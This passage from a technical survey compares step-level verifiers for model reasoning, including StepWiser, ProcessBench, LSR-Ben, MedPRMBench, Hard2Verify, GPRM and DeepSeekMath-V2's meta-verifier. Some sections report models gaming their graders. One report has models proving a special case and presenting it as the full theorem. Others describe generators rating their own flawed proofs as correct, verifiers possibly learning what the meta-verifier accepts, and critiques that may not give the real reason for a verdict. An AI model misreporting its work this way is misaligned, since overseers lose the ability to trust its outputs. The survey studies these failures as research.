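The ratio and effective-reward rules disagree about moderate falls in the success rate. If the rate drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the ratio is 0.56, and the ratio rule marks the chunk as wrong. The effective reward is 0.45, and the effective-reward rule marks the chunk as correct, because four attempts would still usually include a success. The effective-reward rule is also less sensitive to sampling noise. If the true success rate stays at 0.5, the measured ratio will be 0.7 or lower about one time in six, while the effective reward will be zero or lower about one time in a hundred.

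Xiong and colleagues motivate these rules by pointing out that the absolute rule treats a step that raises the success rate from 10% to 50% the same as one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. But with the thresholds they chose, the other two rules also mark both steps as correct, because these rules detect large falls in the success rate but not small ones.

A judge may also be unable to predict some of these labels from the text. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each step changed a solver's chance of reaching its eventual answer, and tested whether other models could identify the steps that mattered. Prompted judges did poorly, and fine-tuned scorers did better. On solutions with wrong answers, the fine-tuned scorers reached about half of the best score that sampling noise allowed, but on solutions with right answers they reached only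 10–20% of it. They did not write out their reasoning, so the result does not directly test a judge like StepWiser.

### How the judge learns

The judge reads the problem, the earlier chunks and one new chunk. It writes an analysis of the new chunk's goal, logic and calculations, and ends with the verdict "Positive" or "Negative". The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.

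For each chunk, the judge makes four attempts, and training favours those that score above the group's average, as in the Spark experiments. If all four attempts give the same verdict, their rewards are equal and the judge learns nothing from that chunk. This became common with the larger model, and training stalled after about 200 steps. StepWiser kept the attempts more varied by loosening the limit on how quickly training can raise an unlikely token's probability.

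Because the reward depends only on the verdict, the judge's analysis can contain mistakes even when the verdict is correct. In one problem, the task is to count the ways to put four distinguishable balls into three identical boxes. A chunk of the solution wrongly divides two of the counts by 3, turning 4 into 4/3 and 6 into 6/3. The judge correctly rejects the chunk because the first count should stay at 4. It then calculates that the second count should be 6/2 = 3, but wrongly says that the chunk got this right. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) addresses this kind of gap in judges that compare two responses to a user, and reports more consistent preferences when training also supervises the intermediate parts of the evaluation.

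### How much each ingredient adds

The table shows ProcessBench scores for judges trained on the ratio labels. Xiong and colleagues did not report a score for the larger model with a written analysis and offline training.

| Output | Training | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Supervised | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Verdict only | Reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Analysis, then verdict | Offline | 23.1 | – |
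| Analysis, then verdict | Reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

For the larger model, the full method gains 24.8 points over the supervised verdict-only judge. Reinforcement learning accounts for 12.2 of these points (49%) and the written analysis for the other 12.6 (51%). For the smaller model, the total gain is 12.1 points, of which reinforcement learning accounts for 10.2 (84%) and the written analysis for 1.9 (16%).

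Reinforcement learning therefore adds a similar amount at both model sizes, while the written analysis adds over six times as much for the larger model. Xiong and colleagues explain that the analysis draws on the model's reasoning ability. The larger solver solves 73.3% of MATH-500 problems and the smaller one 44.7%, so the smaller judge is probably much worse at checking a calculation by redoing it.

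These shares depend on which ingredient is added first, because the two work better together. In the smaller model, a written analysis lowers the score by 1.0 point without reinforcement learning and raises it by 1.9 points with it.

StepWiser's poor offline result may reflect weak training examples more than a general problem with offline training. ThinkPRM and GenPRM succeeded with offline training, but they started from reasoning models and learned from a 32-billion-parameter model's critiques, and those critiques had to match the labels at every step. StepWiser's offline version started from a small chat model, and each of its training examples had to match only one binary label.

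The 12.2 points credited to reinforcement learning may include the effects of other differences between the two judges. The supervised judge read each solution as a conversation and answered with a plus or minus sign after every step, while the reinforcement learning judge had a different prompt. The reinforcement learning runs also used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and StepWiser does not report the same balancing for the supervised judge.

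### Which mistakes the analysis prevents

The next table splits the larger model's results into the two accuracies that make up the ProcessBench score. The percentages are unweighted averages over the four problem sets, calculated from the detailed results.

| Judge (7B, ratio labels) | Errors located | Sound solutions passed | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, supervised | 31% | 53% | 38.7 |
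| Verdict only, reinforcement learning | 40% | 62% | 47.9 |
| Analysis, reinforcement learning | 59% | 63% | 60.5 |
| Analysis, reinforcement learning, unbalanced data | 36% | 73% | 47.9 |

The supervised judge scores 38.7 in the detailed results but 35.7 in the main results. With the higher score, reinforcement learning accounts for 42% of the gain and the analysis for 58%.

Reinforcement learning raised the share of errors located and the share of sound solutions passed by about 9 points each. The written analysis helped almost entirely with finding errors, raising the share located from 40% to 59%. Xiong and colleagues describe a general decline in both accuracies when they remove the analysis, but the share of sound solutions passed fell by only about 1 point on average.

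Balancing the training data mattered as much as the judge's written analysis. Without balancing, the score fell to 47.9 because the judge became too lenient, passing more sound solutions but missing many more errors. The imbalance does not have to be large to matter, because a judge can earn a fairly high reward by usually answering "Positive", and reinforcement learning then strengthens that tendency. In the smaller model's data, 56.5% of the ratio labels were positive, compared with 70.2% of the absolute labels.

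### Does the judge need step labels?

Xiong and colleagues argue that a judge learns more from step labels than from the correctness of the final answer. Their best judge scored 61.9, compared with 43.9 for RL Tango's verifier, which was trained only on outcomes. The two systems also differ in other ways. For example, RL Tango trains its generator at the same time as its verifier.

Later results weaken the argument. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained judges to write an analysis, label every step and predict whether the whole solution was correct, but rewarded only the last prediction. With 3,200 labelled solutions, this raised the ProcessBench score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 63.8 to 77.7, and a reasoning version of the same model reached 85.2. Both models are newer than StepWiser's backbones, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct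 outscored the best single-vote StepWiser judge even before training. The final scores are therefore weak evidence about which training signal is better, but they show that a strong step judge does not always need step labels.

Whether outcome rewards are enough seems to depend on the backbone. When Fan and colleagues applied their method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model used for the larger StepWiser judge, its predictions about whole solutions kept improving, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. They suggest that the model learned a shortcut for predicting whether a solution was wrong without properly checking the steps. A version of the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did not have this problem. Step labels may therefore still be useful for ordinary chat models like those in the StepWiser experiments.

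The same study repeated the test of written reasoning with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Reinforcement learning added 13.9 points when the model wrote an analysis but only 0.7 when it gave labels alone. Verdict-only judges gained far more in StepWiser, 10 to 12 points. One likely reason is that StepWiser rewards the verdict on each chunk directly. Another is that the labels-only Qwen judge gave almost the same output every time, so there were few differences to reward.

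### The best score, and why voting adds little

The larger judge's ProcessBench scores depended heavily on the label rule. The table gives these scores, including those from a majority vote over eight analyses of each chunk.

| Label rule | Verdict only, supervised | Analysis, reinforcement learning | With eight votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 38.9 | 53.8 | 55.8 |
| Ratio | 35.7 | 60.5 | 61.8 |
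| Effective reward | 39.7 | 61.9 | 64.1 |

The ratio labels gave the lowest supervised score but nearly the highest score with reinforcement learning. In the smaller model, the absolute and ratio rules were nearly tied, at 36.1 and 36.2. StepWiser's best score, 64.1, is well below the 73.5 of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer and the 75.2 of GenPRM with one check. Both of those verifiers were trained on data made with the help of stronger models. StepWiser is therefore more useful as a controlled comparison than as the best available verifier.

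Eight votes added only 1.3 to 2.2 points, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to the binary verdict. In a vote on a numerical answer, the correct answer can win with 40% of the votes if the wrong ones are scattered over many values, but with only two possible verdicts, every mistaken vote goes to the same wrong one, so the correct verdict needs a majority. This is probably not the whole explanation, because GenPRM also judges each step as right or wrong and gained 5.3 points from eight checks. Reinforcement learning had made the StepWiser judge's attempts more alike, so the extra votes may have added little new information.

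### Discarding rejected chunks during a search

A judge that assesses one chunk at a time can intervene while the solver is still working. In chunk-reset search, the judge accepts or rejects each chunk the solver writes. The system deletes a rejected chunk, and the solver tries again from the same point, up to five times.

One problem asks for a two-digit number that gives a quotient of 9 and a remainder of 6 when divided by its units digit. The solver correctly derived 5a − 4b = 3 for the digits a and b, then stopped at a = 3 and b = 3 without checking 33, which fails because 33 divided by 3 is 11. The judge rejected the chunk, and on the second attempt the solver ruled out 33 and found 78.

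The next table shows the solver's accuracy with different judges on MATH-500 and on 1,000 held-out problems from NuminaMath, which also supplied the training problems. The judges used the 7-billion-parameter model and the ratio labels.

| Judge | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | Average | Rejected tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 41.5% | 57.4% | 0 |
| Verdict only, supervised | 76.7% | 45.8% | 61.3% | 220 |
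| Analysis, reinforcement learning | 79.0% | 47.5% | 63.3% | 295 |

The supervised judge provides about two thirds of the total improvement, even though it is far worse on ProcessBench. Xiong and colleagues did not try the search with a verdict-only judge trained by reinforcement learning, so the last 2 points could come from either the written reasoning or the reinforcement learning. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to write the analyses.

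The larger number of tokens StepWiser rejects, which the paper takes as evidence that it finds more errors, could also come from rejecting sound chunks. With the smaller model, the judge trained on absolute labels rejected the most text, 1,069 tokens per solution, and gave the lowest accuracy of the three StepWiser judges.

The team also used the judge to choose training data. They picked the solver's correct solution with the highest average chunk score for each problem and fine-tuned the solver on these choices. The solver's average accuracy on the same two test sets rose from 60.1% to 63.0% with the best StepWiser judge. It reached 61.9% with the best supervised judge and 60.9% when the team selected solutions by their final answers alone.

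### Labelling costs and untested cases

Labelling the larger model's solutions took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs, and training the judge took another five days. The smaller model's data contained about 3.5 million chunks, so 16 completions per chunk came to roughly 55 million. Splitting the solutions at blank lines would have raised the total to about 87 million.

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports a ProcessBench score of 34.6 with labels that take less compute to produce than rollout labels, which gave 27.7. A scalar verifier can also learn from outcome labels and judge each step by how much the verifier's own score changes, without rollouts at individual steps. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports 44.9 for an 8-billion-parameter verifier of this kind. That is above StepWiser's supervised judges of similar size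 but well below its judges that write an analysis.

The StepWiser experiments covered only mathematics with checkable answers, and the solvers' traces were short, averaging about 700 to 800 tokens. Xiong and colleagues lacked the compute to test reasoning models, whose traces often contain more than 150 steps when a program splits them at blank lines. They expect chunks to be especially useful for these longer traces. Fan and colleagues tested their outcome-trained judges on tasks where a model uses tools over several turns. The judges improved by only 2.5 to 5.4 points at finding the first error, since such attempts can fail because an action is missing, even when no single step is clearly wrong.

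## General models as critics on tests of finding the wrong step

Most of the verifiers so far were trained for the job. A simpler option is to give a strong general model the problem and the solution and ask it to find the first mistake. The best of these prompted critics beat the best scorers (discriminative PRMs) by a modest margin in mathematics and by a wide margin in science and logic. But on a medical test from 2026, a small scorer trained on the same kind of data as the test beat every prompted critic.

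### The first ProcessBench results

When Zheng and colleagues released ProcessBench in December 2024, the leading critics far outscored the best scorers. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9, and the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5. The best scorer, which the team had trained on PRM800K, scored 56.5, and the best ready-made one, Skywork-PRM-7B, scored 42.1.

Every critic got the same prompt. The team used the majority answer from eight attempts by each open model and a single answer from o1-mini. In one solution, a step relied on the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ). QwQ-32B-Preview tested the identity with θ = 30°, got two values of opposite sign and rejected the step.

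Scorers closed much of this gap within weeks, when the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM reached 78.3.

### Newer critics in mathematics, science and logic

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on ProcessBench and on a new set of 3,595 solutions covering four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Fifteen language models wrote the solutions, and three annotators marked the first wrong step in each and the type of error. The new set uses the same scoring as ProcessBench.

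The table gives results with the models' thinking mode off and on. With it on, they work as reasoning models. Scorers have no such mode.

| Verifier | ProcessBench, off | ProcessBench, on | LSR-Ben, off | LSR-Ben, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 83.4 | 84.4 | 63.8 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 | 55.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 80.1 | 50.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 | 76.5 | 36.7 | 45.4 |
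| Qwen3-4B | 54.1 | 73.6 | 29.3 | 32.5 |
| Qwen scorer, 72B | 78.3 | – | 37.4 | – |
| VersaPRM, 8B | 51.5 | – | 34.1 | – |
| Universal-PRM, 7B | 77.8 | – | 28.7 | – |
| Qwen scorer, 7B | 73.5 | – | 26.5 | – |

The best critic leads the best scorer by 6 points in mathematics and by 27 in science and logic, but only strong critics beat the scorers. Qwen3-32B without thinking is 12 points behind the 72-billion-parameter scorer on ProcessBench and slightly behind it on LSR-Ben. Llama-3.3-70B averages only 22.3 on LSR-Ben.

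None of the newer models matches the 87.9 that o1-mini scored in 2024, though they are unlikely to be worse at checking mathematics. Differences in prompts and settings may explain the gap, and errors in the Olympiad-level labels limit how high any verifier can score.

Most of the scorers were trained only on mathematics, which partly explains their poor results on LSR-Ben. VersaPRM was also trained on other subjects and did better on LSR-Ben than the other small scorers, although it was much worse at mathematics. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) got step labels from planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks in a given order. A planning program can work out whether a move is impossible, leads to a dead end or lies on a shortest route to the goal, so it can give each step an exact grade from 0 to 1 without a human or a language model. Their 7-billion-parameter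 scorer averaged 28.8 on LSR-Ben, slightly above the Qwen scorer of the same size.

### From scores to verdicts

A critic names the step it judges wrong, but a scorer that returns only numbers needs a threshold to pick one out. Zheng and colleagues used the same threshold for every part of ProcessBench. Sun and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of the nine subjects, using 20 flawed and 20 sound solutions that they then excluded from the test.

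This avoids applying one subject's threshold to another, but 20 solutions of each kind is a small sample. If a scorer judges half of them correctly, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 11 points, so the threshold that works best on the sample may work poorly on the rest. The scorer Llemma-OPRM-7B passed 85.4% of the sound solutions in physics but only 1.0% in inductive reasoning. It located few of the errors in physics and only about a quarter in inductive reasoning, so its scores probably carried little information in either subject, and the threshold mainly determined whether it accepted or rejected nearly everything.

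Sun and colleagues also compared how the four best scorers and the four best critics failed on flawed solutions. On average, the scorers flagged a sound step before the first error in 22.7% of cases and missed the first error in 52.7%. The critics flagged a step too early in 28.6% and missed the first error in 26.6%. Scorers were weakest on false outside knowledge, missing 67.2% of these errors, while the critics missed 28.9%. The critics were weakest on miscalculations, and GPT-5.5 with thinking off missed 43.2% of them.

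GPT-5.5 also flagged a step before the real error in 41.7% of all flawed solutions. Some of these false alarms may come from the prompt, which says that steps are numbered from 0 but labels the first one step 1. A critic that found the error but counted from 0 would report the number of the step before it.

### MedPRMBench and a scorer with the right training data

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than ProcessBench, is a test built from 6,500 medical questions. Each question comes with a correct chain of reasoning and a copy into which a language model inserted errors. Physicians reviewed the results. In one example, the altered chain contains a made-up blood test result at step 5, uses it in two later steps and still reaches the right diagnosis.

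The verifier has to judge every step. The main measure, PRMScore, averages two figures:

$$\text{PRMScore} = \tfrac{1}{2}F1_{\text{err}} + \tfrac{1}{2}F1_{\text{cor}}$$

$F1_{\text{err}}$ is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps that the verifier catches and the share of the steps it flags that are wrong. $F1_{\text{cor}}$ is the same calculation for correct steps. Both are F1 scores in the usual sense, unlike the ProcessBench score.

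| Verifier | PRMScore | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 74.6% | 76.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 73.7% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 57.5% | 60.4% |
| Med-PRM-Reward v1.0 | 56.1% | 83.8% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 39.0% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained as a scorer on the benchmark's data | 86.6% | 75.7% |

Among smaller open critics, medical models averaged 54.8% and reasoning models 53.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released new models, so 75.4% is probably no longer the best score for a prompted critic.

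A verifier can catch many wrong steps by flagging almost everything. QwQ-32B caught the most in the table but accepted only 15.9% of the correct steps. Med-PRM-Reward v1.0, a previously released medical PRM, also flagged too many correct steps, though the problem was milder. The scorer trained on the benchmark's data caught fewer wrong steps than GPT-5.4 but outperformed it overall because it rarely flagged correct ones. It accepted 95.2% of the correct steps in the altered chains and raised a false alarm on only 2.0% of the unaltered chains.

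The Qwen3-8B scorer was trained on the same kind of inserted errors that MedPRMBench contains, because its training data came from the same process, applied to 6,870 other questions. A second scorer, built on Llama-3.1-8B, did even better on MedPRMBench, at 87.2%, but scored only 25.2 on ProcessBench, where the Qwen3-8B scorer reached 55.3 without any mathematical step labels. A high score on MedPRMBench can therefore reflect either a general ability to find errors or familiarity with this kind of inserted error.

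Omissions remained hard to detect after training. The Qwen3-8B scorer caught 97.5% of the steps with altered quantities but only 53.4% of those with a missing prerequisite and 68.8% of those with a missing safety check, which leaves no false statement for the verifier to notice.

### Why rankings change from test to test

The tests differ in where the errors come from and in what the verifier has to report.

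| Test | Reasoning | Errors | Required from the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | Mathematics | Made by the solver | First wrong step |
| LSR-Ben | Science and logic | Made by the solver | First wrong step |
| PRMBench | Mathematics | Inserted | Verdict on every step |
| MedPRMBench | Medicine | Inserted | Verdict on every step |
| Hard2Verify | Olympiad mathematics | Made by the solver | Each step, the whole solution or the first wrong step |

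PRMBench (2025) is the source of the PRMScore measure and most of the error categories in MedPRMBench. Three of the tests, LSR-Ben, PRMBench and MedPRMBench, also label each error by type. The verifier does not have to name the type, and the labels only let researchers see which kinds of error it misses.

A few false alarms lower a verifier's score much more when it must find the first error than when it is scored on each step separately. Suppose a verifier accepts each correct step with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It passes a solution with ten correct steps only if it accepts all ten, which happens about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 0.99 per step, the figure is about 90%.

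This may be part of why two scorers can nearly tie on one test and be far apart on another. Skywork-PRM-7B and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer got 65.1 and 65.5 on PRMBench, but 42.1 and 73.5 on ProcessBench. The definition of an error also matters. PRMBench counts a redundant step as an error, whereas a ProcessBench annotator would normally accept a step that is true but unnecessary. The Qwen scorer was weak on redundancy, scoring 49.0 compared with 65.6 for o1-mini.

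### GPRM: a view of the later steps

The ranking of critics and trained verifiers can also reverse from one benchmark to another. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, trained generative PRMs from Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters. The larger one beat o1-mini on PRMBench, 74.6 to 68.8, but lost to it on ProcessBench, 75.8 to 87.9.

For each step, GPRM reads the problem, the earlier steps, its own verdicts on them, and all the later steps. It then writes four checks: whether the step is valid in itself, agrees with the earlier steps, holds up in the later ones, and still serves the problem. An early version of the 4-billion-parameter model scored 72.3 on ProcessBench with all this information, 61.1 without its earlier verdicts, and 56.3 without the later steps. On PRMBench, removing the later steps lowered the score by only 1.3 points.

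Later steps can show that an odd-looking step was useful. They can also reveal the final answer, and a wrong answer is a strong clue that some step was wrong. GPRM may have learned to use this clue, because in part of its training data the researchers continued the flawed solutions to a wrong final answer.

A prompted critic on ProcessBench reads the whole solution before it answers, while an ordinary scorer judges each step from the text up to that point. Some of the critics' lead may therefore come from seeing the later steps. This advantage is less useful during a search, when those steps do not exist yet. GPRM then needs each candidate step extended into a full solution, which raised the number of tokens by 72%.

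GPRM also did well on Agent Error Bench, which contains records of AI agents doing household tasks in a text-based world, shopping online and answering research questions. The 14-billion-parameter version located the earliest error in 54.0% of the records, although it had trained on mathematics. GPT-4.1 located it in 28.0% with a direct prompt and in 45.0% as part of AgentDebug, a system built to find such errors. The comparison is a weak test of general models as critics because GPT-4.1 is an older model without a thinking mode, and no current reasoning model was included.

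### Errors in proofs by frontier models

GPT-4.1 was a much weaker critic than GPT-5 on *Hard2Verify*, scoring 21.3 to GPT-5's 69.7 at finding the first error. The benchmark consists of 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent Olympiad-level problems. Most of the problems are open-ended, such as those asking for a proof, so a verifier cannot rely on knowing the answer. A step also counts as wrong if it is true but poorly justified.

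The table gives a score for each task, calculated as on ProcessBench. A solution counts as correct only if all its steps do.

| Verifier | Every step | Whole solution | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 70.9 | 83.3 | 45.3 |
| Universal-PRM, 7B | 60.3 | 41.5 | 26.0 |
| Qwen scorer, 72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
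| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

The Qwen scorer fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 here, and Llama-3.3-70B from 58.0 to 2.5. The weaker critics failed because they accepted nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B's two published averages for the step task imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 10% of the wrong ones. Another open critic, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted a proof step that checked an identity at a single value and then claimed it held in general.

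Rankings change from task to task even within this one benchmark. Universal-PRM is well ahead of the larger Qwen scorer at judging individual steps but behind it on the other two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats gpt-oss-120B at judging individual steps but loses to it at finding the first error.

Some of this is due to the prompt. The figures in the last column come from asking critics directly for the first wrong step. When the researchers instead asked for a verdict on every step and took the first negative one, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5 from 69.7 to 75.7, but Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Judging every step probably makes a strong critic check more carefully but helps a weak one little. With only 200 solutions, differences of a few points are uncertain.

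### Model size, reasoning ability and written output

A prompted critic usually has a larger backbone than the scorer it is compared with, reasons better and writes out its checking, and any of these could explain why it does better. Prompting itself is not an advantage. In two comparisons that used the same backbone for both, the trained scorer did better than the prompted critic, even though the scorer wrote nothing. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 19.9 on ProcessBench as a prompted critic and 56.5 after Zheng and colleagues trained it as a scorer. Qwen3-8B scored 57.5% on MedPRMBench as a prompted critic and 86.6% as a trained scorer.

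Larger models are generally better prompted critics. On ProcessBench, Llama-3.1 scored 5.1 with 8 billion parameters and 52.7 with 70 billion, although Qwen2.5 scored 52.2 with 14 billion and 49.3 with 32 billion. Larger models also tend to reason better, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of size. Skill at solving problems is not enough to make a model a good critic. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, which specializes in mathematics, scored 45.5 as a critic, while the general model of the same size scored 61.2.

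The thinking modes in LSR-Ben give a cleaner comparison because they change how a model reasons without changing its size. Thinking raised Qwen3-4B's score on ProcessBench by 19.5 points to 73.6, above the 65.9 that Qwen3-32B scored without thinking. So in mathematics, more reasoning can make up for an eightfold difference in size.

In science and logic, Qwen3-4B with thinking scored 32.5, below the 36.7 that Qwen3-32B scored without it. With thinking on for both, the larger model led by 2.9 points on ProcessBench and 12.9 on LSR-Ben. The lead was largest in analogical and abductive reasoning (inferring causes from observations), where nearly all the errors were logical, so scientific knowledge does not explain most of the difference between the two benchmarks.

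The effect of written output is the hardest to isolate, because thinking mode makes a model write more as well as reason differently, and the critics could write a critique before their answer even with thinking off. In the StepWiser experiments, the same backbone located more errors when it wrote an analysis, but both judges were trained.

In Hard2Verify, gpt-oss-20B's score for judging every step rose from 59.7 to 70.9 when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to high, which lets it write more before answering. Taking a majority vote over 4 to 16 low-effort answers barely changed the score. Extra text therefore seems to help a critic much more when it goes into one longer check than when it is split among several short ones.

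## DeepSeekMath-V2: judging proofs and checking the judge's criticisms

A program can mark a school word problem by comparing one number with an answer key. This does not work for proofs, because every attempted proof of a theorem ends in the same statement, whether or not the argument supports it. Rollout labels fail for the same reason, since they also need a known answer. Proof assistants such as Lean can check proofs mechanically, but only those written in a formal language, and language models usually write proofs in ordinary prose.

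In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) trained a generative verifier for prose proofs and used it as the reward for a proof-writing model. They report that models trained only on final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws. In a second check, a model reads the verifier's criticisms and decides whether the flaws are real.

### Grading a proof

The verifier checks the key steps of a proof and any questionable steps, describes the flaws it finds, and then gives the proof one of three grades. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1. A proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and one with a fatal error or a serious gap gets 0. A proof that relies on a result from a published paper without proving it cannot get 1.

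For training data, the team collected 17,503 proof problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematical experts graded a random sample. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning. If the experts' grade is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(1 - |s' - s|\big)$$

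where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. Giving 0.5 to a proof that the experts graded 0 earns half the reward, and giving it 1 earns nothing.

### Checking the criticisms

This reward depends only on the grade. Suppose a proof divides by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$, and the experts give it 0.5. A verifier that also gives 0.5 gets the full reward, even if it marks a correct inequality elsewhere in the proof as wrong. StepWiser's reward has the same weakness.

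Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's critiques, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. A critique gets 0 if all the flaws it reports are invented and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if every reported flaw is real, unless it is badly expressed or its grade does not fit the flaws. The rating $R_{\text{meta}}$ then multiplies the verifier's reward:

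$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(1 - |s' - s|\big) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

In the example, the verifier now receives a reward of 0 for reporting only the invented complaint, 0.5 for reporting both it and the division, and 1 for reporting only the division. The team trained the improved verifier on both kinds of expert rating, so a single model can both judge proofs and check criticisms of them.

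On held-out proofs, the average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier that gave these ratings had also supplied the reward in the verifier's training, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts rather than writing better critiques. Shao and colleagues give no expert ratings for the same comparison.

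The meta-verifier also checks only the flaws that a critique reports, not those it misses. If a critique reports no flaws, the meta-verifier is instructed to treat that as reasonable, even when the proof has obvious errors. Checking a reported flaw is easier than searching a proof for unreported ones, and the verifier still loses reward for missing a flaw if its grade is then wrong. But the rule may encourage leniency in doubtful cases. If a proof deserves 0.5, a verifier that reports no flaws and grades it 1 earns a reward of 0.5, whereas one that gives the right grade but invents a flaw to justify it earns 0. *ScalePRM* had a judge review its own verifications for missed errors as well as false ones.

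### A generator that grades its own proof

The generator starts from the trained verifier, but when Shao and colleagues asked it to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

They therefore rewarded the self-assessment as well. If the verifier gives the proof a grade $s$, the generator gives itself $s'$, and the meta-verifier rates the self-critique $R_{\text{meta}}$, then a correctly formatted response earns

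$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

The table works out this reward for self-critiques that the meta-verifier fully accepts.

| Verifier's grade | Generator's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator always gets a higher reward for reporting a failure than for hiding it, and a higher reward still for fixing the proof. The reward therefore encourages it to look for flaws and repair them before it answers.

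A generator can still exploit a verifier's oversights. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems, reports that models sometimes changed the problem slightly, for example by proving a special case and presenting it as the full theorem. Every step of such a proof may be valid. DeepSeek's grading rules give 0 to a solution that does not address the problem, but the verifier has to detect the change. In *QED*, a single verifier that had to check the problem statement, citations, structure and individual steps together repeatedly missed critical issues.

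### Labelling hard proofs by repeated checking

As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the verifier needs new training examples. Expert grading becomes slower for the same reason. Shao and colleagues automated it in three steps:

1. The verifier writes several independent critiques of each proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each critique that reports a flaw several times, and the critique counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
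3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest grade are valid, the proof gets that grade. If no critique contains a confirmed flaw, the proof gets 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

Suppose five of eight critiques list no errors, and the other three give the proof 0 because of the same unjustified claim. A majority vote would pass the proof. If the rule instead requires two valid critiques, and the meta-verifier confirms all three, the proof gets 0. This rule suits hard proofs, where most critiques may miss a subtle error, but it depends on the meta-verifier to reject false alarms.

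In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure for the agreement.

### Contest results

For the hardest problems, the system began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each. In each round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight critiques, and had the generator write a revised proof for each pair, producing 512 new proofs. It stopped after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 checks.

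Experts graded the best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved four from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and received partial credit on a fifth. Both results are at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

These results come from the whole system, run with a very large amount of computing. Shao and colleagues did not run the contests without the meta-verifier, so the scores do not show how much it contributed. A proof that passes all 64 checks can also still be flawed. If each check independently has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, all 64 will almost never miss it. If the chance is 2%, they will all miss it 27% of the time, and more often if the checks tend to miss the same things.

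### Does the critique give the real reason for the verdict?

A critique can report a real flaw that did not cause the verdict. For example, a verifier might be inclined to reject a geometry proof because language models usually get geometry wrong, and then find a real gap to justify the rejection. Because the gap is real, the meta-verifier would accept the critique, and a person checking the proof would find it useful. But the critique would be a poor basis for predicting how the verifier will judge the next geometry proof.

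*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim with a witness, such as a counterexample or a failing test, that lets someone check the claim. Readers can trust a critique that has a good witness, whatever led the verifier to write it. A verifier's acceptance of a proof is harder to support this way, because no single piece of evidence shows that a long proof has no errors.

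To test what a judge's verdict depends on, researchers can change something irrelevant and see whether the verdict moves. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had language models compare pairs of summaries, one written by a language model and one by an older program. They hid the labels saying which was which, showed them correctly, swapped them, or replaced them with an official-looking badge that carried no information. For a verdict $r$, texts $X$ and labels $C$, a reliable judge should satisfy

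$$P(r \mid X, C) = P(r \mid X)$$

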